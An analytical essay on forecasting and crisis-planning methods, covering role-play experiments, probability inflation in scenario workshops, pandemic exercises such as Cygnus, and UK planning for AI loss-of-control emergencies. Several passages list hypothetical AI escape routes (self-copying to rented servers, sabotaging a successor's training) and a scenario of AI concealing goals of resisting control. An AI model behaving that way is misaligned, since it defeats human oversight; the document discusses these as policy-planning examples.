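For comparison, other people, mostly students, read about the same conflicts and used their unaided judgment to pick the most likely decision. Green also emailed 558 specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and 21 of them sent forecasts. On average across the six conflicts, the role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided group 28%, compared with 27% for random guessing.

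The game theorists beat guessing only because of one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) left this case out because the board's opponents were absent, so nobody had to react to them. On the other five conflicts the game theorists scored 28%, no better than chance, while the role-players still scored 61%. The averages imply that the game theorists got the drug case right about 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the role-players. The advantage of role-playing seems to arise when the outcome depends on how people respond to one another.

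Commentators on the first study suggested that game theory might suit some types of conflict better than others. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had chosen to make predictions about. These were an employee's grievance over her pay band, a telecoms takeover, and a 1975 dispute in which Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam on the Euphrates. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for these three conflicts combined with the five earlier ones that involved interaction.

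| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football pay dispute | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
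| Euphrates water dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players' forecasts were the most accurate in all eight conflicts. If they and the game theorists had been equally accurate, the chance of the role-players winning every time would have been 1 in 256. Their average lead over unaided judgment was 31 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17 to 45 if the eight conflicts are treated as a random sample. The advantage is probably large, but its size is much less certain than the 105 role-plays might suggest, because repeated role-plays of one conflict provide evidence about that conflict only.

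Few people expect this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and conflict specialists how accurate each method would be. The median estimates were 50% for forecasts by game theorists and 40% for those by student role-players.

That scepticism can do harm when it leads people to ignore an accurate forecast. Green describes a New Zealand electricity company, Contact Energy, whose executives role-played their competitors in a new wholesale market in 1999. The behaviour in the role-play differed so much from what they expected that they ignored it. A manager later told Green that the exercise had predicted the future correctly, "as we were to find out to our cost", though this is only one person's recollection.

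### Thinking about a role is not enough

Planners often use a simpler method, in which one analyst imagines how each party sees the situation and writes down what it would do. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this method on nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to think through the roles before predicting the decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the university students 33%, while guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

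The benefit therefore seems to come from the interaction. An analyst working alone has to guess how the union will respond to an offer and how the managers will then react, and an early mistake makes the later guesses unreliable. In a role-play, other people supply these responses. They may also get angry or lose patience, which an analyst writing a memo can easily leave out.

Green did not assign people to the methods at random. Many of the role-players and unaided judges came from different classes or from Armstrong's older experiments, and the game theorists were volunteers. Differences between the groups could explain part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to have doubled the students' accuracy. Armstrong argues that the design, if anything, favoured the game theorists, because they had chosen to take part and had a professional reason to do well.

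Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the game theorists' poor results, since those who took 40 minutes or longer were right 30% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were quicker. Longer experience in the field didn't help either. Green found no sign that any of them had built a formal model, so the experiments tested the judgment of game theorists more than game theory itself.

Green also tested structured analogies, in which experts think of similar past conflicts and base their forecast on how those ended. Forty-one experts on conflict made 60 forecasts this way and got 45% right, while experts who used no formal method were right about a third of the time. The gap of roughly 12 points has a margin of error of about 16 points even if every forecast is treated as independent, so the improvement is plausible but not established. The method needs only one person, so it is worth trying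 alongside a role-play. For an escaped AI model, an expert might draw on computer worms or leaks from biological laboratories, and would have to decide which similarities matter.

### From eight disputes to an AI crisis

In all these experiments, participants chose from a short list that contained the real outcome or something close to it. For six of the eight conflicts in the table, someone had compiled the list after the conflict ended. A minister facing a new kind of AI crisis has no such list, and the outcome that matters may be one nobody has thought of. The experiments therefore provide evidence of forecasting value but almost none about coverage.

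Even when forecasters choose from a list of options, it isn't always clear which one is right. Green asked five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. In three of the eight conflicts, most raters thought no option fully matched the real decision. Role-players' forecasts still had the highest average usefulness, 6.6, compared with 4.3 for the game theorists and 4.1 for random choices, so the imperfect matches don't seem to explain why role-players did better.

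The role-players also knew who the parties were and that a conflict had already begun. Role-playing can help predict how a cloud company would respond to an order to shut down an AI model, but not how likely the model is to escape. In an event tree, it could supply the probabilities for branches where people have to agree on something. It is much less suitable for branches that depend on what the AI does, because people can't imitate an advanced AI as well as they can imitate a union negotiator.

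Repeating the exercise with several groups can also improve accuracy. Suppose a conflict has three possible outcomes, and each group has a 60% chance of reaching the real one and a 20% chance of reaching each alternative. A single session will mislead a planner 40% of the time, but the most common result from ten groups, with ties broken at random, will be right about 89% of the time. This fits Green's data well. The most common result was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, though the 95% confidence interval for seven out of eight runs from 47% to nearly 100%.

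Ten short role-plays with students are probably more useful for prediction than one elaborate wargame with officials. Officials are still needed to find gaps in a government's powers, since students won't know what those powers are.

Less common role-play results are also useful to planners. Armstrong recalls a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. People using unaided judgment put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12%, while 42% of role-plays ended in cancellation. The contract was cancelled. Both methods would count as wrong in a tally of correct predictions, but a 42% chance of cancellation would have justified preparing for it. Green's main results count only correct choices, so they don't show whether an outcome that appears in 42% of role-plays happens about 42% of the time.

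Finally, the evidence comes largely from two close colleagues, Green and Armstrong. In 2005 Green could find no comparable studies except his own and Armstrong's. Of the 158 role-play forecasts in the 2002 study, 119 came from Armstrong's earlier experiments, and the 2005 study added only 30 new forecasts to the 75 it reused. Armstrong expected reviewers to reject Green's first paper, so with the editor's permission he told Green that the journal would accept it if he responded reasonably to any substantive concerns. This doesn't make the results wrong, and both men asked for further tests. Armstrong particularly wanted someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work.

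Language models could play the roles much more cheaply than students. The old conflicts would test them poorly, because the published outcomes may be in a model's training data and the model may recognise a dispute despite the false names. A fair test would use conflicts that ended after the model's training cutoff and have human groups play the same ones. Repeated runs would also need to vary more than they have in some automated wargames.

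### When detail inflates probabilities

A role-play produces one sequence of events at a time, and the players don't have to estimate its probability. Scenario workshops often ask people to imagine many futures and then judge how likely each one is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the effect of this exercise on political experts and reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post about these experiments, he asked about the possible disintegration of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy.

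The experts had to replace a vague possibility with specific stories. For "Canada breaks up", for example, they considered a future in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the full set of outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and the average expert's total for Canada was 158%.

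The mistake would lose an expert money if he bet on his own probabilities. If each possible outcome had a ticket that paid $1 only when that outcome happened, and he bought every ticket at a price in dollars equal to the probability he gave that outcome, he would spend $1.58 and get back $1.

The experts also raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen, so their forecasts became less accurate. This is weaker evidence than the 158% total, which is wrong whatever happens to Canada. Two topics provide very few independent outcomes, and any exercise that makes people take dramatic change more seriously will seem to reduce accuracy when nothing dramatic happens.

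Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are readier to doubt their own. Foxes are generally the better forecasters, and a planner would be most likely to invite those who specialise in the subject. In the scenario exercises, however, these specialist foxes inflated their probabilities most. Hedgehogs dismissed the stranger stories, so their forecasts suffered less. Because hedgehogs forecast worse in ordinary conditions, it makes more sense to keep foxes on the panel and change how they give their probabilities than to replace them with hedgehogs.

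Here is how the inflation could work in an AI crisis workshop. An expert is asked what the first serious AI crisis of the next five years will be, and initially gives loss of control 5%. The workshop then takes her through four ways it could happen:

- a model copies itself onto rented servers (she gives this 4%);
- an employee helps a model to escape (3%);
- AI agents spread through software updates (4%);
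- a model sabotages the training of its successor (3%).

Each figure looks modest, but they add up to 14%. The same exercise on cyberattacks raises that category from 15% to 26%. She hasn't reconsidered the other possibilities, so no other figure falls to offset these increases. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| First serious AI crisis within five years | Before | After the workshop | Scaled to 100% |
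|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 15% | 26% | 22% |
| Loss of control | 5% | 14% | 12% |
| Another kind of crisis | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| No serious crisis | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| Total | 100% | 120% | 100% |

The simplest remedy is to divide every figure by the total, as in the last column. This removes the contradiction but keeps most of the distortion. The expert's estimate for loss of control is still more than twice her original one, and her estimate for any crisis has risen from 30% to 42%, although she received no new evidence. The categories that the workshop explored in most detail also gain probability at the expense of those it neglected. If the organisers had spent the afternoon on engineered pathogens, the estimate for "another kind of crisis" would have risen instead.

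A better approach is for the expert to first estimate how likely any serious AI crisis is, then divide that probability among the kinds of crisis, and then divide each kind's share among the detailed stories. If loss of control gets 5%, its four stories and any routes not on the list have to share that 5%, so raising the probability of one means lowering another's.

Forcing the detailed stories to fit within the expert's original 5% can also cause errors. That figure may have been too low because she had never considered software updates as a route, in which case the limit would discard what she learned from the stories. A sensible compromise is to make both estimates and compare them. If she can name a specific fact she had overlooked, she should raise the category's probability and decide which others to lower. Otherwise, she should keep the original figure, even if the stories now feel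 more real.

Organisers can also collect probabilities before the workshop begins, or get them from a second group that hasn't read the scenarios. Either step takes very little effort and would show how much reading the scenarios had changed people's estimates. This matters most for methods that generate scenarios in bulk, because readers could make this mistake on every one of, say, 200 well-written crises.

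### A Delphi workshop and a crowd

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026) compares two ways of pooling forecasts, a Delphi exercise and a crowd of online forecasters, on a subject closer to AI. RAND asked both groups when China would be able to make its own advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. China needs these machines to make AI chips, but US export controls restrict its access to them.

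In October and November 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, an online platform, asked participants two questions. The easier one was whether a Chinese organisation would produce, before 1 January 2026, deep ultraviolet machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. The harder one was whether a Chinese organisation would produce, before 1 January 2030, extreme ultraviolet machines, the most advanced kind, that could process at least 90 wafers an hour. RAND did not score the answers, so participants had less reason to work hard on them than in an ordinary forecasting contest.

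The crowd's final forecast was 37% for yes on the question with the earlier deadline, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024). The answer is almost certainly no. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) argue that forecasts for commercial machines of this type should start from the mid-2030s, and those for the more advanced EUV machines from the late 2030s.

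ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), a short summary of RAND's report, says that the two groups identified similar factors and that the Delphi group was slightly more accurate. This is weak evidence that Delphi is the more accurate method, because only one question has resolved and the deadline for the second is still years away.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the answer is no, the crowd's forecast of 37% scores 0.37², or about 0.14, and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04. Even if 37% had been exactly the right probability, the 20% forecast would have had a 63% chance of scoring better, because it scores better whenever the answer is no.

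Comparing methods reliably takes many more questions, unless the difference between them is very large. Suppose a better method lowers the average Brier score from 0.18 to 0.16, and the difference between the two methods' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.15 across questions. An experiment would then need about 440 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the method lowered the score by 0.10 instead, about 20 questions would be enough. Green could learn something from eight conflicts only because the role-players' advantage was so large.

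Delphi's accuracy matters here because horizon scans use a version of the method to choose their topics, and the largest survey of AI risks used it to collect probabilities. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critical review that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. The lithography comparison adds useful evidence about Delphi's accuracy but can't settle the question.

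### Testing the four methods

Of the four methods for producing scenarios, red-team wargaming has the strongest support from these experiments, though even that is indirect. In Green's role-plays, the players mostly negotiated over a single decision. A full wargame adds an umpire, surprise events and elaborate rules, which could make its predictions better or worse. For instance, an umpire who wants to teach a lesson could easily push every group towards the same wrong ending.

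None of the experiments tested horizon scanning, morphological analysis or cross-impact matrices. The British follow-up of horizon scanning compared predictions with later expert opinion, but had no control group that made predictions without a scan. The climate researchers who used a cross-impact matrix to find missing emissions scenarios compared one set of judgments with another. Tetlock's results suggest what could go wrong when people assign probabilities to a set of vivid futures produced by any of these methods.

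Intelligence analysts use set procedures called structured analytic techniques, such as red team analysis, to organise and challenge their reasoning. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose combining these techniques with forecasting and scenario planning. They expect the combination to improve analysts' judgments about the future, but their paper doesn't report a trial.

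The order of the steps could matter a lot. Writing scenarios before forecasting may lead analysts to inflate their probabilities, as Tetlock's experts did, but forecasting first might lead them to defend their numbers and write unimaginative scenarios. An agency could test this by randomly assigning analysts to one order or the other, giving both groups the same questions with deadlines within the year, and having outsiders judge the scenarios without knowing which group wrote them. A third group should spend the same amount of time on ordinary research, to check whether any apparent benefit comes only from thinking about the questions for longer.

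Researchers could test coverage in a separate experiment without waiting years for results. Green's participants chose from a list, but in this experiment teams would write their own. Each team would receive a disguised account of a real cyberattack, laboratory accident or financial panic that stops just before the decisive event. Some teams would use morphological analysis to list what might happen next, some would use a cross-impact matrix, and others would brainstorm for the same length of time. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used would then check whether its list included the real event.

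Every team's list would need the same maximum length, since a longer list is more likely to include the right answer by luck. If brainstormed lists included the actual event half the time and lists from a better method included it 70% of the time, researchers would need about 90 lists from each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if many teams worked on the same few cases. With three or four people per team, testing the three methods would require roughly 800 to 1,100 participants, about as many as the 933 role-players in Green's 2002 study.

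## Case histories of influence on decisions

Evidence that an exercise or a scenario list influenced a one-time government decision comes mostly from minutes, budgets and later inquiries. A government decides only once whether to build a national testing system before a pandemic, so researchers can't study that choice the way they study a forecasting question, which they can put to hundreds of people.

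A convincing case of influence on a decision requires a specific change, such as a new law or budget line, a document that links the change to the exercise or list, and a reason to think the change would not have happened anyway. The last is usually the hardest to find. If a ministry buys masks after an exercise held during an outbreak abroad, it may have done so because of the outbreak alone.

### Cygnus and its 22 lessons

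In October 2016, more than 950 people from British ministries, health services, local emergency partnerships and prisons spent three days on Exercise Cygnus. The scenario opened in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, describes in detail what officials did afterwards.

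The organisers drew 22 lessons and concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. For example, neither hospitals nor social care could expand quickly enough. Officials had already noted problems with hospital capacity, contact tracing, quarantine and protective equipment after an exercise on SARS in 2003.

Ministers discussed pandemic planning in February 2017, and the following month officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in response to the Cygnus exercise. The board drafted an emergency bill and completed some work on managing large numbers of deaths. The records link this work directly to Cygnus, and officials were not reacting to a pandemic at the time, so the case passes all three tests reasonably well.

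Most of the other work stalled. At the February meeting, ministers had also agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. The board's work plan, dated two months later, included none of these. The board missed its deadline of early 2018 and did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

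Brexit explains only part of the delay. In August 2017 the head of the government's civil emergencies unit had already warned that the health department was short of resources for the programme, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the work would have been late anyway. The board may even have done some harm, since Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, said it reassured him that everything was under control.

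The exercise also started in the seventh week of the pandemic, so players couldn't discover that they had no means of stopping one at the start. A smaller exercise, Alice, came closer to what Britain needed in 2020. In February 2016, its participants responded to a simulated outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. They discussed quarantine and asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before.

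Exercise Alice produced 12 recommended actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone and completed neither of these two. South Korea expanded its laboratories and isolation beds after its own outbreak, and it identified and isolated Covid-19 cases quickly in January 2020. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, but it suggests that governments change budgets more readily after a real outbreak than after a simulated one.

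In March 2015, four English hospital centres tested how they would handle Ebola. They were confident about treating one patient but foresaw serious problems with several at once. Shortly afterwards, the health service began a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, which created four treatment centres, with eight beds in total, for airborne diseases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry considers the programme a notable success in preparing for small outbreaks.

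However, only the timing links the programme to the exercise. A witness from NHS England said that the health service set it up mainly because avian influenza, MERS, SARS and other diseases that spread through the air were still a danger, and the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had not yet ended. Officials may have started the programme because of the real outbreaks, and the exercise may then have helped them decide what to build.

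### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a series of pandemic exercises, from January to August 2019. In the scenario, H7N9, a strain of influenza, had begun to spread steadily between people (City of Chicago, 2019). The final exercise lasted four days. The participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council (HHS, 2020).

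In the scenario, air travellers spread a respiratory virus from China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. Officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die, according to a New York Times account quoted in Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020). The Trump administration took little action on many of the exercise's lessons, according to the Times report as relayed by HuffPost.

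The dates make this apparent failure of influence a weak test. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) dates from October, and US health officials learned of the new disease in China on 30 December. That left two or three months, which is enough time to rewrite a contact list but not to build up a national stockpile.

Earlier warnings provide stronger evidence. The majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) describes decades of warnings from officials and experts that poor planning would hamper a response. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed biological incident plans and reports on exercises and real incidents from 2009 to 2019. It recommended that four departments communicate their priorities for exercises and monitor the results.

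### Planning around a single worst case

Cygnus used influenza because it was the only pandemic in Britain's national risk assessment. For each risk, officials wrote a "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible version. The 2019 assessment had two for infectious disease in humans. An influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people, while a newly emerging disease, which officials modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, would kill 200.

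The two scenarios' death tolls differ by a factor of 4,100, and neither scenario covered a coronavirus that spread almost as easily as influenza. SARS and MERS were both recent, so the UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejected the argument that nobody could have foreseen such a disease.

The choice of scenarios also determined which responses officials considered. They left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effects were hard to predict, so planners assumed mass illness and prepared to cope with it. In the scenario for a new disease, officials assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Neither scenario gave planners a reason to prepare for national contact tracing, because the influenza outbreak seemed too large to stop and the new disease outbreak seemed small enough to stop with existing staff.

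Katharine Hammond, who ran the civil emergencies unit from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. She said that a government can't plan for everything, so it builds general capabilities and adapts them, and that her unit didn't have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. The workload is a real constraint, since three versions of each of the 95 entries in the 2026 register would make 285. But a government needs a second version only where the first would leave out an important capability, and in this case one extra scenario would probably have been enough to reveal the gap.

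The government has since partly changed its approach. In September 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a range of scenarios for each risk, in a review the civil emergencies unit had requested. The 2022 assessment then described pandemics more generally. This change came two years before the Inquiry's findings, so the pandemic itself and the Academy's review are more likely causes.

In its reply to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not depend on one scenario, and noted that its guidance already requires departments to consider several. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for general capabilities. It also promised to pilot, by 2026, a form of risk assessment based on how prepared the country is instead of how likely each risk is.

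The Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), states that pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission and that the government has held its largest ever pandemic exercise. The UK Health Security Agency has published its own scenarios, including a novel coronavirus pandemic.

The national register has changed less. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), some risks have several entries, such as separate ones for tidal, river and surface water flooding, though each entry still has one reasonable worst-case scenario. The pandemic entry now allows for an unknown pathogen but still assumes that half the population falls ill, as the 2014 influenza scenario did.

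### Do probabilities help or narrow attention?

The Royal Academy of Engineering also advised the government not to let likelihood determine its priorities, because officials can't estimate it confidently for every risk. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry agreed, as did two former chief scientific advisers. Oliver Letwin, a former minister for government policy, pointed out that a very unlikely event with a huge impact still has that impact when it happens.

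Montgomery and Nelson (2020) write in *The Rise of the Futurists* that decision-makers tend to round small probabilities down to zero. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI and the US aviation authority did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. Focusing on probability can also delay action during a crisis. Former UK cabinet secretary Mark Sedwill said the government was slow to act on Covid-19 partly because it concentrated on how likely the worst case was (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*).

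The argument for assigning probabilities to scenarios is that people judge likelihood even when nobody asks them to, often badly. Montgomery and Nelson favour imaginative scenarios but warn that frightening ones lead people to ignore probability altogether. They cite the "one percent doctrine", under which officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty, and link it to the American fixation on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

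They also relay an argument by Nancy Kanwisher about the Cold War. In 1960, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Kanwisher thinks that planning for surprise attacks encouraged the US to keep its weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental war more likely. If so, the scenarios had a large and harmful influence. But her argument rests on the resemblance between the scenarios and the policy, not on a recorded decision, and a general fear of surprise attack could have produced both.

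A reasonable worst case depends on an unstated probability, because someone has to decide which extremes are too unlikely to include. Stating the probability lets other people dispute it, but it must also refer to the right event. In July 2018 officials told the new health secretary that the yearly chance of an influenza pandemic was 3%, based on three in the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. The 3% covered every influenza pandemic, including mild ones, while the death toll applied only to the worst. A minister who combined the two figures would overestimate the danger from influenza, and neither figure covered pandemics of other diseases.

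Many decisions need only a rough probability. Suppose a standby testing system costs £100 million a year and would reduce the damage from a pandemic by £30 billion. It is worth the money if the yearly chance of such a pandemic is above about 0.33%. Officials who disagree over whether the chance is 1% or 3% can still agree to pay for it. Probabilities therefore seem much more useful for deciding how much to spend than for deciding which scenarios to examine.

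### Which cases get written up

Organisers have more reason to write about an exercise that changed a decision than one that didn't. Suppose they run 100 exercises, and ten change a decision. If they write up eight of those ten and nine of the other 90, about 47% of the published cases will show influence, although the true rate is 10%.

Public inquiries bias the evidence in the other direction, toward failure. They are held after disasters to find out what went wrong, so they don't cover preparations for, say, a pandemic that never came.

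It is even harder to tell whether prevention worked. Britain screened travellers and traced contacts during the West African Ebola epidemic, and had three cases with no onward spread. These measures may have prevented an outbreak, or the three patients might have infected no one even without them, and the record would look the same.

Preparing for one emergency can also help in another. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the no-deal Brexit work had made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy and had learned much about the supply of medicines. A case history that followed only the pandemic recommendations would miss this benefit. Dowden was defending a decision that had taken staff away from pandemic planning, so his account warrants some caution.

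Comparing participants with non-participants would give better evidence than either kind of story. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums in England and Wales, the partnerships that plan for emergencies, took part in Cygnus. Researchers could check whether those eight had better pandemic plans by early 2020 than the other 34. With so few participants, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 55 percentage points in the share with an adequate plan. The eight may also have been keener from the start. Organisers could choose participants by lottery when they can't include everyone.

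### AI in registers, emergency plans and laws

Britain has published several sets of AI scenarios. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its 2023 set widely and that demand for it continues, but this does not show that the scenarios changed any decision. The office intends its 2026 set as a shared starting point for long-term planning across government. In the most extreme of its five scenarios, AI systems hold significant control over critical systems and conceal goals of resisting human control, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

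In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next national risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. A Cabinet Office minister replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that the register treats AI as a "chronic" risk and that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. The guide to the national register published that July still classes AI as chronic.

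The classification matters because the government assesses chronic and acute risks by separate methods. It defines chronic risks as long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. Acute risks are sudden events that need an emergency response. The chronic category suits job losses or growing dependence on AI, but a model that copied itself to outside servers would need a response within hours or days. The register does require officials to explain how chronic risks could worsen acute ones, for example by making cyberattacks faster.

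Real events seem to have influenced the 2026 register more than imagined ones. The UK Government says it added an entry on digital failure because of lessons from the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and one on cyberattacks against water systems because of reported attacks. It does not credit a scenario exercise for either entry.

Another parliamentary question was about how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control. In the science department's answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) described research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work. This research may make an incident less likely, but it isn't a plan for responding to one. The House of Lords Library notes that the department has had a unit for coordinating work on AI risks since 2023, so it already has a body that could write such a plan.

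The library also reports that the government commissioned the RAND study of loss-of-control emergencies. Somani and colleagues recommended a shared definition of loss of control with criteria for detecting it, clear procedures for escalating an incident, containment measures that developers can use quickly, and protection for whistleblowers. They also asked governments to consider requiring developers to report incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents, including some losses of control, to the state's emergency services office. Britain had no AI-specific law when the library prepared its briefing for a debate in January 2026.

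The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants a UK law that would let the government obtain information from AI companies during an emergency, direct their actions and restrict access to their models, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. TechRound reports that the MP Alex Sobel, backed by 11 others, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centres and AI systems in an emergency.

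Players in RAND's exercises doubted that the government could shut down infected machines selectively, a weakness that Sobel's amendment would address. But no known record connects the exercises to the amendment, and the campaign group ControlAI supported the amendment, so lobbying is at least as likely an explanation.

According to The Strategist, an Australian policy site, China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines set out severity levels and a four-phase response. There seems to be no public record of which scenarios or exercises, if any, persuaded Chinese officials to include AI.

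Chatham House recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" treaties and agreements, because leaders in a crisis have no time to negotiate from scratch. Cygnus offers some support for this. The readiness board finished few things, but one was a draft bill, which needed lawyers' time but no new laboratories or hospital beds. A draft order to cut off an escaped model's access to cloud computers would also require few resources. Officials would still have to name someone to keep it up to date, and the work on Alice and much of the work on Cygnus failed at this step.

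## Keeping a scenario set current as AI changes

Scenario sets need updating as much as draft laws do, and AI scenarios need it almost immediately. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) worked on its AI scenarios from August 2024 until April 2025, its cutoff for new material, and published them in July 2025. CFG warns that even one or two months can substantially change AI's projected path. By that standard, the scenarios may already have been out of date by publication, and 17 months have passed since.

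Part of the work was already out of date before the cutoff. Outside experts gave feedback in structured sessions in November 2024, before the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an open-weight model that made the American lead look smaller. CFG responded by writing a new ending for its takeoff scenario, but had no time for another structured round of feedback.

Most of the other methods are no quicker. Conservation scientists scan once a year, the largest survey of AI risks took three months to collect answers, and a full-scale wargame can take a year to plan. By contrast, a computer filters combinations in seconds, and a language model can fill in a cross-impact matrix within days. People spend the months agreeing on drivers, commenting on drafts and writing the stories, so it makes sense to keep as much of that work as possible and replace only what is out of date.

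### How the drivers have aged

CFG gave most of its candidate drivers a threshold, which makes them unusually easy to check. (It mentions 25 candidates, but its published lists contain 22.) The result of one driver, the US presidential election of November 2024, was known before drafting ended.

Another driver, the speed of AI uptake, has since been settled. The threshold for quick uptake was a billion people using AI every week, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), so this driver no longer distinguishes one future from another. A planner could replace it with one that is still uncertain, such as how many hospitals could work for a week without AI.

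The driver on automated AI research is harder to score. CFG counts research as automated once AI agents could make the whole process at least three times as fast, even if nobody uses them that way. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

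The 26% share does not determine how much faster research gets, though. If that work now took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). For research to be three times as fast, people would also have to do the other 74% about 2.2 times as fast, which is possible because they use AI too. The driver therefore remains undecided, but the estimated share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, less time than the scenario project took.

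Job loss is far below its threshold, which is a rise of five percentage points in US unemployment caused by AI. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), so even if AI had caused all of it, the rise would be less than five points.

CFG counts an open-weight model as powerful if its training took more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. At the growth rates CFG uses, the largest training run passes that threshold in 2025 in at least four of the five scenarios. Developers also keep getting more out of the same amount of computing, so models below the threshold can eventually be more dangerous than the ones CFG had in mind. A threshold based on what a model can do would last longer.

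### A discovery that no driver contains

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says they told the US government first and are withholding their methods. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

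None of the 22 published drivers covers this event. The nearest is "guardrails against misuse", but it concerns people using AI to do enormous harm, and here no guardrail had failed. Another covers protecting AI companies against the theft of model weights and algorithmic secrets, whereas the most valuable target is now a piece of mathematics. A third, on decisive strategic advantage, mentions hacking military sites, but only as a way to undermine nuclear deterrence. A strict assessor would record a miss, though a more generous one might accept one of these drivers as a match.

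The omission matters to a crisis planner because responding to the event means answering questions that the scenarios leave out, such as which allies to tell and how quickly banks could change their software if another developer published the same weakness.

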